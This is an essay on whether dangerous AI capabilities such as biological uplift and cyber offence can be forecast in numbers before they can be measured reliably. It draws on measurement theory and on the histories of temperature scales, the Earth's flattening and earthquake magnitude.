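# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Forecast in Numbers Before They Can Be Measured Reliably

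## What a quantitative forecast of an AI capability says

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into a well-defended computer network and guiding an amateur through the production of a virus. Such a test, called an evaluation, consists of a set of tasks or questions and a way of scoring the model's performance. Many evaluations are pass-fail, so the only reported result is whether the model reached a set threshold. Others rank models, showing for example that this year's model does better than last year's.

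Forecasts and safety policies often have to estimate how much better a model will be, how soon it will arrive and how much damage it could do. People state these estimates as percentages, dates, dollars and deaths. Whether anyone can justify such figures before there is a reliable measure of capability depends a good deal on what each figure refers to. A single forecast can leave this unclear.

### One forecast, four readings

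*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

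Taken literally, the 1.5% is the probability of a defined event. Checking whether the event happened requires counting deaths and establishing that people caused the epidemic, which may be hard but doesn't involve measuring an AI system. "Five times as likely" also has a plain meaning, since probabilities have a fixed zero. However, a 2028 without such an epidemic would hardly favour one figure over the other, because both make that outcome at least 98.5% likely.

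The supposition contains a different kind of forecast, about a future score on a named test. The institute also asked when AI would reach that score, and most participants expected it after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, so the forecast was indisputably wrong. A score forecast requires a test that stays the same and scoring that other people can repeat, but the test doesn't have to measure anything important.

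We cannot infer how much better AI has become at virology from a fivefold rise in risk. The specialists may have thought that a small gain in skill would get many would-be attackers past some practical barrier, or that even a very large gain would matter little because the laboratory work stays difficult.

The same study comes closer to stating an amount of capability when it deals with uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had, such as textbooks and a search engine. Uplift on a single task can be measured as the share of people who succeed with the AI minus the share who succeed without it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes two scenarios in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.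 Oddly, the median specialist put the epidemic risk at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza, a little below the 1.5% for a good result on a written test. With 46 respondents the difference may well be noise, but it is a reason not to treat stated risk as a measure of how capable the specialists imagined the AI to be.

Finally, a forecast can be read as an amount of expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and added up. If the event kills at least 100,000 people, a 0.3% annual risk comes to at least 300 expected deaths a year and a 1.5% risk to at least 1,500. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of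 an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the change in probability gives an average epidemic of roughly 1.4 million deaths. The harm figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the size of epidemics, which no test of an AI system could check.

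A forecast of harm can be stated in deaths or dollars, which are easy to add and compare, but AI research must supply a defensible link between a test result and a change in what attackers manage to do. A forecast of an amount of capability instead needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains. Measurement theorists have studied in detail when such a scale exists.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

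In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members did not agree. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had co-invented one of the scales they argued over, a scale of loudness, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement very loosely, as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and sorted scales by which changes to the numbers leave them just as useful. The lowest scale uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. The other scales carry more information and allow fewer such changes.

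| Scale | Permitted transformation | Example | A claim that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation: x′ = f(x), where f always increases | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | This mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a greater than 0 | Celsius to Fahrenheit: multiply by 9/5, add 32 | This rise in temperature was twice that one |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a greater than 0 | Inches to centimetres: multiply by 2.54 | This rod is twice as long as that one |

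An order-preserving transformation keeps every ranking but may stretch some gaps and shrink others. An interval scale allows only multiplying by a constant and adding a constant, which preserve the relative sizes of gaps but not the ratios between values. For example, 60 and 30 degrees Celsius are 140 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so the first number is twice the second in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or the Kelvin scale. Stevens later distinguished a stricter group, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as absolute scales. These have a natural unit and permit no transformation. Counts and probabilities are on absolute scales, so a forecaster can give the chance of an epidemic without first settling what kind of scale capability has.

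Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and they score 20, 40 and 50 on a test. The score rose by 20 and then by 10. If the scores form an interval scale, progress slowed, and no permitted transformation changes that conclusion. For example, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula converts the scores to 68, 104 and 122. The gaps become 36 and 18, so the first is still twice the second.

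If the scores are only ordinal, any other numbers in the same order describe the three models equally well. The original scores of 20, 40 and 50 rise by 20 and then by 10, so progress appears to slow. Their cubes, 8,000, 64,000 and 125,000, rise by 56,000 and then by 61,000, so progress appears to speed up. Since the choice between the two sets of numbers is arbitrary, the claim that progress in the capability slowed is neither true nor false.

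Averages have the same weakness. Suppose one company's two models score 20 and 50, and another company's two models both score 40. The averages are 35 and 40, so the second company is ahead. If every score is cubed, the averages become 66,500 and 64,000, and the first company is ahead. Any trend line fitted through average scores has this problem, and so does any date a forecaster reads off the line for reaching a given amount of capability.

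The scores are still meaningful as counts of correct answers. The developer's models did gain 20 points and then 10, and a score of 55 for next year's model is a valid forecast. Inferring ability from the scores is harder, because the function relating the two might curve at almost any point. Later attempts to make it linear include capability indices, which combine many tests, and time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete.

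Stevens saw no good in outlawing averages of ordinal data, noting that psychologists routinely took them and often got useful results. Statisticians have been harder on the scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that statistical software was following the scheme despite early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. This is a serious objection to using the scheme as a rulebook for choosing statistics. It has much less force against the example of the three models, which rules out no calculation and only shows that a particular conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

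### Reliability and construct validity

A test can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with its scale. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is how well a test measures the attribute its users take it to measure. A test can be high in one and very low in the other.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in a body of writing, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. It is very reliable, because anyone who runs the same model over the same text should get nearly the same number each time. But it has obvious gaps as a measure of what a finished system can do, and Pachocki listed several himself. According to Mint's *What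 is perplexity metric*, he conceded that it does not directly correspond to any task people care about. He also pointed out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Two systems with identical perplexity could therefore differ widely in their ability to find security flaws.

The opposite case would be a trial in which four novices try to grow a harmless virus in a real laboratory with an AI system's help. This is close to what biosecurity specialists worry about, but the result would be too noisy to rely on because another four novices might do far better or far worse. Recruiting more novices would make the result more reliable, whereas repeating a perplexity measurement would not turn it into a measurement of laboratory skill.

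The Virology Capabilities Test probably lies somewhere between the two. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a benchmark of how well language models answer expert-level virology questions. A stable score is good evidence of that ability, but whether it is also good evidence about the risk of epidemics depends on how much of the work of making a pathogen consists of knowing the answers.

Perplexity also has a scale problem. Pachocki presented it as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which is its logarithm. The two rank models identically, but they can give different impressions of the pace of progress. If the loss falls in equal steps from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8, then perplexity, with natural logarithms, falls from 2.72 to 2.46 to 2.23, in steps of 0.26 and 0.23, so progress that looks steady in the loss appears to slow in perplexity. Pachocki also expects that, as models near the unknown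 lower limit of the loss, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That implies the loss is not an interval scale for intelligence, though it may be one for prediction.

### Who needs to know how much

Developers need magnitudes mainly because of capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer or a law requires some action. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes this level in words, as a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold requires the company to apply stronger safeguards.

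Deciding whether a model has crossed such a line takes only an ordering, since the model either meets the description or falls short of it. Choosing where to put the line, how far below it to begin preparations, and how much to spend once a model crosses it takes more than an ordering. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents, which cannot be determined from a ranking of models.

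Pachocki's proposal would replace the verbal line with a numerical one. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It adds that he expects new capabilities to appear around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. That range is an extrapolation, not a proposed limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. One company could easily check its own models against a numerical limit, but nobody could say whether the limit was too strict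 or too lax without knowing what models can do on either side of it.

Regulators have to weigh the cost of a rule against the harm it would avert, and for some rules they can do this without a scale of capability. In the epidemic study's scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the median specialist thought that two measures together would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards), and the law would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A legislature can compare the drop of 0.85 percentage points with what screening costs, although it has to trust the specialists' estimates, which is a separate concern.

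Forecasters can choose questions whose answers someone will eventually be able to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The same experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Dollars have a true zero, so we can meaningfully say that the second figure is 52% higher. Slow progress means AI that is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The second is clearly more advanced, but no unit measures the distance between them, so a reader who expects something about halfway between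 has no sound way to turn that expectation into a dollar figure.

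## Whether quantification has to wait for measurement

The missing unit between slow and rapid AI progress is one instance of a general objection to forecasting dangerous capabilities in numbers. The objection has four premises:

1. A forecast of how dangerous a capability will become asserts differences or ratios of capability, for example that next year's model will be twice as good at finding security flaws.
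2. Such assertions have a meaning only on an interval or ratio scale.
3. Nobody may treat a scale as interval or ratio until reliable measurement has shown it to be one.
4. No evaluation of persuasion, cyber capability or biological uplift has shown this.

If all four premises are true, no such forecast is warranted yet. The first doesn't cover forecasts that state only the probability of an event, since probabilities have their own scale. The second follows from the permitted transformations that Stevens described, and the fourth depends on evidence, which differs between fields. The third is a general claim about how scientists come to use numbers. It can be tested, because historians have studied how several physical quantities got their scales.

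### The coordination problem

The third premise would require researchers to measure first and settle the type of scale afterwards, but they seem to need some theory of the thing they are measuring before they can tell whether a measurement is any good. Philosophers call this circle the coordination problem, because it concerns how to coordinate a quantity in a theory with a procedure for finding its values. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) illustrates it with mass. To test a theory of mass, a physicist has to compare its predictions with reliable measurements of mass. But to find out whether a balance is reliable, the physicist already needs some theory of how mass relates to force and motion.

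AI developers face the same circularity. To check whether scores on a cybersecurity evaluation rise evenly with capability, a developer needs another way to know how capable the models are, and most of the other ways are evaluations with the same problem.

One solution is to stipulate a standard. In the 1920s, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach considered the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. No experiment can confirm this, since an undetectable force might stretch everything in the new place by the same proportion, including any second rod brought along as a check. Reichenbach concluded that the statement is neither true nor false, but a rule that people adopt so that they can compare lengths at all. He called such rules coordinative definitions. The physicist Ernst Mach had earlier taken a similar view of thermometers. Fluids expand unevenly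 relative to one another, and Mach held that there is no fact about which of them expands evenly with temperature until people choose one as the standard.

The American physicist Percy Bridgman wanted to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so a length found with a ruler and a length found by timing light pulses would count as two different quantities. This removes the circularity of needing to know a quantity in order to check the procedure that measures it, but it also means the procedure's results can never be wrong. If a developer defined cyber capability as the score on its own evaluation, every score would be correct, but a high score would give nobody a reason to worry.

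Tal also objects that stipulation makes every change of standard look arbitrary, when scientists had experimental reasons for their choices. Bas van Fraassen and Hasok Chang, two philosophers who revived the problem in the 2000s, accept the circularity but deny that it is harmful. On their view, scientists must settle what temperature is and what counts as measuring it together, often over centuries, by using each to correct the other. Whether this solves the problem or just describes trial and error in a favorable way depends on the details of the case, and Chang works through one at length in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

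### How temperature became a quantity

People first judged temperature by touch, which orders things from cold to hot unreliably. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

The thermoscope, a tube with no numbers on it in which a fluid rises and falls, improved on judging heat by feel. Isaac (2019) points out in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that its makers had no independent proof that whatever moved the fluid was also what people felt as heat. They had noticed only that the fluid's movement roughly matched what people felt. Where the two disagreed, people came to trust the thermoscope, for example when it showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to how they feel. This was reasonable because different observers using it ranked temperatures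 in the same order.

A thermoscope gives only an ordinal scale. To put comparable numbers on it, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards. A thermoscope is enough to find a fixed point. If its fluid returns to the same height every time the instrument stands in melting ice, that is good evidence that ice always melts at the same temperature. Boiling water was harder to use as a fixed point, because water can heat past its usual boiling point without boiling.

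Makers then marked the fluid's height at freezing and at boiling, called these 0 and 100, and divided the distance between them into equal parts. In doing so they assumed that equal rises in the fluid stand for equal rises in temperature. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's comparison of three thermometers, each filled with a different liquid:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
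| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put the five states in the same order, and they agree at 0 and 100 because their makers fixed those two points. Between them, the readings differ widely. Someone who heated a bath through these states would conclude from the mercury thermometer that it warmed in four equal steps. The water thermometer would show steps of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees, so the warming would seem to speed up. The same ambiguity arises when test scores and their cubes describe the same AI models equally well.

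Nobody could resolve it by checking the fluids against the true temperature. To find how a fluid's height varies with temperature, an experimenter has to measure both, and measuring temperature requires a thermometer. Before anyone has built one, as van Fraassen put it, "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. A bath has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree when placed in it together, even if they are built differently. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault varied the density of the air inside them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this comparability as a minimal condition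 for treating something as a measurable quantity. Passing the test was not final proof, since someone could always think of another feature to vary. According to the NYU notes, Regnault's comparisons also stopped at about 340°C and did not establish that air expands evenly. Thermometers of one type can agree perfectly with each other even if they all stretch the same part of the scale.

At about the same time, a theory gave equal intervals a meaning. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular fluid. In the definition he later settled on, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the hotter temperature to the heat it gives out at the colder, or T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. An ideal engine running between boiling and freezing water would take in about 1,366 joules for every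 1,000 it gave out, so the boiling point is about 1.366 times the freezing point. This is a ratio scale with a true zero. No ideal engine exists, but Thomson and others used experiments on real gases to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the theoretical scale, and they found that the departures were small.

Scientists had by then used numbered thermometers for more than a century. If they had followed the third premise, Regnault would have had nothing to compare, and Thomson would not have had the observations by Regnault that he used to calculate his first scale. So the premise fails as a rule about what researchers may assume to make progress, though it works better as a rule about what they may assert. In 1750, someone who claimed from a mercury thermometer that a bath had warmed by equal steps would have been nearly right, but would have had no good answer to someone whose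 water thermometer showed unequal steps.

### Epistemic iteration and convergence

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration and defines it, in the passage Isaac quotes, as a series of stages of knowledge, each building on the one before to achieve certain aims better. Each new instrument had to mostly agree with the old one, or nobody would have accepted that it measured the same thing. Once accepted, it could correct the old one.

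Repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee that its results will converge. Three things helped with temperature. The ordering of hot and cold was mostly stable from early on. The three liquids in the table put all five states in the same order, although water gives the wrong order just above freezing, where it contracts as it warms. Some events, such as the melting of ice, also happen to recur at nearly the same temperature. Finally, methods with different weaknesses came to agree. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces, far beyond the range of mercury, by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

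Isaac thinks this sort of agreement is the mark of successful measurement, and gives the number of particles in a mole as an example. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron and divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. With modern values, that is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or about 6.02 × 10²³. The random motion that Perrin used as evidence was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Isaac argues that when methods with such different assumptions give nearly the same number, the number reflects something in the world. Chang is more reserved about claims to have reached the truth, but a forecaster can rely on the number under either view.

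Capabilities are less certain to follow the same path. If an attribute is ordinal by nature, researchers would never converge on an interval scale for it, however many tests they compared. Tal doubts that repeated refinement will work for well-being questionnaires as it did for temperature, because deciding what the questionnaires should measure involves ethical judgements. Tests of dangerous capability share some of this difficulty, since people have to decide which tasks count as dangerous. One advantage they have over questionnaires is that researchers can run the same model on many tests without its mood or memory changing in between.

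### Whether measurement needs numbers

The third premise also assumes that quantification and measurement happen in a fixed order. Mari, Maul and colleagues (2017) argue in *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement* that either can occur without the other. They use "quantity" to mean an attribute with quantitative structure, such as length, and "quantification" to mean giving something a numerical value. They treat measurement as a way of getting dependable information about an attribute, and they think procedures can be more or less like measurement depending on how good that information is.

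Quantification is not sufficient for measurement, because people can produce numbers that deserve no trust. For example, dividing someone's postal code by their shoe size follows a clear rule, so it would count as measurement under Stevens's loose definition, but the result is uninformative. Forecasts deserve the same suspicion, since a stated percentage may come from a carefully built model or from a guess.

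Measurement does not require quantification either. Length is a quantity, but a person can check whether a rod is between one and two metres long and record only a pass or a fail. The paper also asks whether all the work on temperature before about 1760 should fail to count as measurement merely because nobody yet knew that temperature was a quantity. The date is open to argument, given how much Regnault still had to do in the 1840s. The paper distinguishes discovering what structure an attribute has from measuring it.

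Mari and colleagues' most relevant example for AI is a test of students' statistical reasoning. Researchers can analyse the answers with the Rasch model, which estimates each student's ability from their right and wrong answers and treats that ability as a continuous quantity. Mari and colleagues regard this treatment as a modelling choice that researchers can justify by how they use the results, without proving that ability really has this structure. That seems right for a teacher who wants to know which students need help. But a forecaster who extends a trend line relies much more on the sizes of the gaps between ability estimates, so the same choice could make the forecast wrong.

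Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, uses "quantify" more strictly, to mean being justified in measuring an attribute on an interval scale. In this sense of the word, the third premise is close to true by definition, and the disagreement with Mari and his co-authors is partly about words. The remaining question is what can justify an interval scale. Ohnesorge looks for differences that, to a high level of precision, stay stable under controlled conditions and agree across instruments. Temperature and electric current meet this standard, but in his view well-being and mental health have not.

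### How theory tells researchers which numbers to expect

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961) that a field usually needs a great deal of qualitative experimental and theoretical work before measurement becomes fruitful. Textbooks give the opposite impression, that scientists collect numbers first and then find the theory that fits. Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* (1997) summarises Kuhn as saying that scientists often can't get numbers that compare well with a theory until they know which numbers to look for.

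Newton's theory, for example, describes an ideal pendulum, but a real one has a string with some weight, a bob with some size, and air resistance. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, quote Kuhn's observation that an experimenter who ignores these will get only the roughest agreement with the theory. Working out how much each one matters already requires a theory of pendulums.

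Kuhn also denied that there is one standard for how closely theory and measurement must agree. In spectroscopy, the study of light split into its wavelengths, scientists expected the two to match in the first six or eight digits, while in theoretical work on the brightness of stars they often accepted agreement within a factor of ten. The phrase "reliable measurement" in the third premise therefore has no fixed meaning across fields. A forecast of harm that is right to within a factor of ten might well be good enough for a government deciding whether to spend a million dollars or a billion.

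Researchers who use theory to judge instruments may keep correcting their results until they see what they expect. In 1929 the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge compared several measurements of the speed of light. Rosa and Dorsey had reported 299,710 kilometres per second, give or take 30. Birge corrected this to 299,790, give or take 10, which put it within 6 of Albert Michelson's more recent 299,796. The correction was probably a good one, since the modern value is about 299,792, but it was well over twice the error Rosa and Dorsey had allowed. Agreement between measurements is stronger evidence when the people correcting them don't know what answer to expect.

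Kuhn's account gives limited support to either side of the argument about AI. If he is right, researchers may legitimately expect particular numbers before they have measured them, but they need a theory to do so. Research on AI capabilities has produced far more test scores than theory.

### Newton's prediction of the Earth's shape

Isaac Newton calculated the size of the Earth's bulge at the equator in his *Principia* (1687), before anyone had measured it. Ohnesorge (2023), in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, reconstructs the dispute that followed. The physics is simple enough that one can tell what came from measurement and what came from theory.

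The unknown magnitude was the Earth's flattening, f = (a − b)/a, where a is the distance from the Earth's centre to the equator and b the distance to a pole. A perfect sphere has a flattening of zero. The Earth's rotation offsets about 1/289 of gravity at the equator, a fraction that follows from three things people had already measured: the length of the day, the size of the Earth, and the rate at which bodies fall.

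Suppose two shafts full of water, one from a pole and one from the equator, met at the centre of the Earth. For the water to stay still, the two columns would have to press equally hard at the bottom. Rotation lightens the water in the equatorial column by 1/289 at the surface, and this effect falls steadily to zero at the centre, so the average is 1/578. If gravity pulls towards the centre with equal strength at every depth, the equatorial column has to be longer by the same fraction.

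The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens reached this answer in 1690. Newton got a much larger one because he held that every particle of matter attracts every other. On his theory, the bulge itself exerts gravity, and the pull weakens towards the centre of a uniform Earth. For a fluid of uniform density, this raises the multiplier from 1/2 to 5/4, and 5/4 of 1/289 is about 1/231, almost the same as Newton's own figure of 3/692. In modern units, Newton predicted that the equator lies about 28 kilometres further from the centre than the poles, and Huygens predicted about 11.

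Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques, astronomers at the Paris observatory, then contradicted them both with a survey of a north-south line through France. An arc of roughly 57,000 toises (an old French unit of about two metres) was 97 toises shorter in the north than in the south. That implied an Earth stretched at the poles, with a flattening of −1/95. John Desaguliers, an ally of Newton, replied in 1724 that the possible errors in the survey were larger than the 97 toises. Expeditions to Lapland and Peru in the following decades confirmed that the Earth is flattened at the poles, and the modern figure is about 1/298, or 21 kilometres.

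So for a time the best theoretical forecast was more accurate than the most careful direct measurement, which got even the sign wrong. Under a strict reading of the third premise, Newton should have waited for the Cassinis' measurements before giving a number.

Newton's success had limits, though. He and Huygens used the same measured inputs, but their estimates of the Earth's flattening differed by a factor of 2.5, entirely because of their theories. The true value lies between the two, since the Earth is denser towards the centre and Newton had assumed that it was uniform. Huygens's calculation also shows that a robustness check can give false reassurance. He tried two laws for how gravity varies with distance from the centre and got 1/578 and 1/579, but both versions shared the assumption that led him astray.

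Ohnesorge also gives a reason not to wait for a settled theory. Newton, Huygens and the Cassinis disagreed about what gravity was, yet they criticised each other's measurements productively for decades. In his account, they needed to assume only that the same conditions would give the same result and that results would vary between conditions according to some law. They could then treat a discrepancy as an error and look for its cause, such as a pendulum swinging too widely or a clock expanding in the tropical heat. Researchers who disagree about what AI capability is could work the same way, provided they treat conflicting test results as something to explain.

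### Earthquake size

The history of earthquake size is a closer parallel to the search for a scale of dangerous capability, because the meaning of earthquake size changed, while flattening meant the same thing throughout the dispute.

The first widely used earthquake scales ranked intensity, meaning the shaking and damage at a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria that included seismograph readings, "general panic" and a "great disaster". Ohnesorge points out that nobody had grounds for thinking that the difference between levels III and V was the same size as a two-level difference higher up. The criteria also sometimes conflicted, so the same shock at the same place could get different levels depending on which one an observer used. The scales were still useful, because residents could report what they had seen and seismologists mapped the reports to find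 faults and areas at risk.

In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter proposed giving each earthquake one number, its magnitude. The basic formula is M = log₁₀(A/A₀), where A is the largest swing that a seismograph recorded and A₀ is the swing that a chosen standard shock would have caused at the same distance. The standard shock therefore has magnitude zero, and each additional unit means a swing ten times larger. The seismologist Susan Hough told Roos that the numbers had no units and that Richter set the zero at the smallest earthquake anyone could record at the surface under ordinary conditions.

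Magnitude precisely described seismograph readings. In 1935 seismologists hoped that it also tracked the energy an earthquake releases, but they could not confirm this directly. They extended the scale beyond southern California by modelling how rock, depth and the type of wave affect the readings. In 1966 Keiiti Aki defined seismic moment as the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Moment has a true zero and a plain physical meaning. If the same fault slips twice as far, the moment doubles. *Magnitude, moment, and measurement* (Miyake, 2017) connects this change from an empirical scale to a physical one with an advance in the theory of how earthquakes happen.

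For about thirty years, seismologists worked productively with numbers whose deeper meaning they hadn't established. They eventually got a proper scale, but it measured something different from what most people had cared about. Kanamori notes in *The size of earthquakes* (1980) that damage depends on where and when an earthquake happens as well as on its physical size. A single number for the whole earthquake is little use for mapping local danger, and Ohnesorge reports that seismologists in this century have returned to using residents' reports of intensity to help reduce risk.

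AI researchers could face the same trade-off. They might find a scale for some property of a model that has equal intervals and good agreement between tests, yet be unable to say how much damage a given value would cause. Seismologists need information about soil, buildings and population, as well as an earthquake's moment, to estimate deaths. AI researchers would need similar information about attackers and defences to estimate damage from a capability score.

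### When theory can supply the number

The third premise is ambiguous about what researchers have to measure. Newton had no measurement of the Earth's flattening, but flattening is a ratio of two lengths, so the measurement of length already provided a scale for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, density, which scientists find by dividing mass by volume. Before anyone has measured a quantity like this, a forecaster can know that it makes sense to say one value is twice another.

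Many of the outcomes that matter in AI forecasts also already have a scale. The share of novices who complete a laboratory task is a proportion, and losses to cybercrime are sums of money. Forecasters can predict either without settling whether capability itself has equal intervals. But Newton also had reliable inputs and a formula that connected them to the answer, and AI forecasters are much worse off in this respect. Developers know how much computing power they use in training and how well a model predicts text, but no accepted theory converts those figures into a number of successful attacks, and Pachocki's extrapolation of perplexity doesn't provide one. Forecasters therefore have to extend past trends or rely on specialists' judgement, and the case for trusting these methods rests mainly on how well they have done before.

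A general trait such as persuasiveness, by contrast, is more like temperature before Regnault. People know persuasiveness only through tests, and no theory yet defines it in terms of something they can already measure. The third premise is about right for a claim that one model is twice as persuasive as another. Researchers may adopt an interval scale as a working assumption and see whether different tests come to agree on it, but until they do, a forecast can't rely heavily on that assumption.

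A forecaster can repeat the calculation on several defensible scales and keep the conclusions that hold on all of them. Suppose mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are each marked from 0 at freezing to 100 at boiling. When the mercury thermometer in a bath reads 75, the alcohol reads 70 and the water 57, so the bath is past halfway on all three scales. When the mercury reads 50, the others read 44 and 26, so whether the bath has reached halfway depends on the fluid. The protection this gives depends on which alternatives the forecaster includes. Huygens's two laws of gravity, for example, were too similar to reveal his mistake.

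## Whether capabilities have magnitudes at all

Physicists could develop a scale for temperature only because temperature is a quantity. If levels of hacking skill can only be ranked, no amount of research will produce a scale on which equal steps are equal gains. Critics of psychological measurement have raised this worry since the nineteenth century. It also applies to AI evaluations, which likewise infer ability from performance on tasks.

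Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates two objections that critics often conflate. The first is about the measurement procedure. For example, nobody has shown that equal steps on a happiness survey correspond to equal differences in happiness, though a better survey or theory might fix that. The second, known as the quantity objection, is about the attribute itself. If levels of happiness have an order but no distances between them, even a better survey could not measure such distances.

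People describe an ordinal scale as one whose distances are unknown, which is partly why they confuse unknown distances with nonexistent ones. Someone may know that one crowd was larger than another without knowing by how much, but crowds have sizes, so a careful count would reveal the difference. If happiness is ordinal by nature, one person can be happier than another, but there is no amount by which they are happier.

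The confusion also affects a familiar criticism of test scores, that they may be related to the real ability logarithmically instead of linearly. For example, a critic might warn that cyber capability could double with every 10 extra points on a cyber evaluation. Capability can double only if it comes in amounts, so, as Larroulet Philippi points out, this sort of criticism assumes that the quantity objection is false. The criticism gives researchers a reason to look for the right curve relating scores to capability, but if the quantity objection is correct, no such curve exists.

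### Von Kries against Fechner

In the second half of the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner, a German trained in physics, claimed he could measure the intensity of sensations in the same sense that physicists measure length. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries thought this was impossible in principle. He argued that we can call one increase equal to another, or twice as large, only if both are of the same kind. An inch is the same anywhere on a ruler, but in a series of increasingly strong sensations, each step differs in quality from the last. Asking whether two steps are equal therefore makes no more sense than asking what length is equal to a second. He thought pain was the clearest case, because nobody can say what it would mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another.

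The weak point in von Kries's argument is its appeal to what we can imagine. He expected anyone who reflected impartially to agree with him, but Fechner evidently disagreed.

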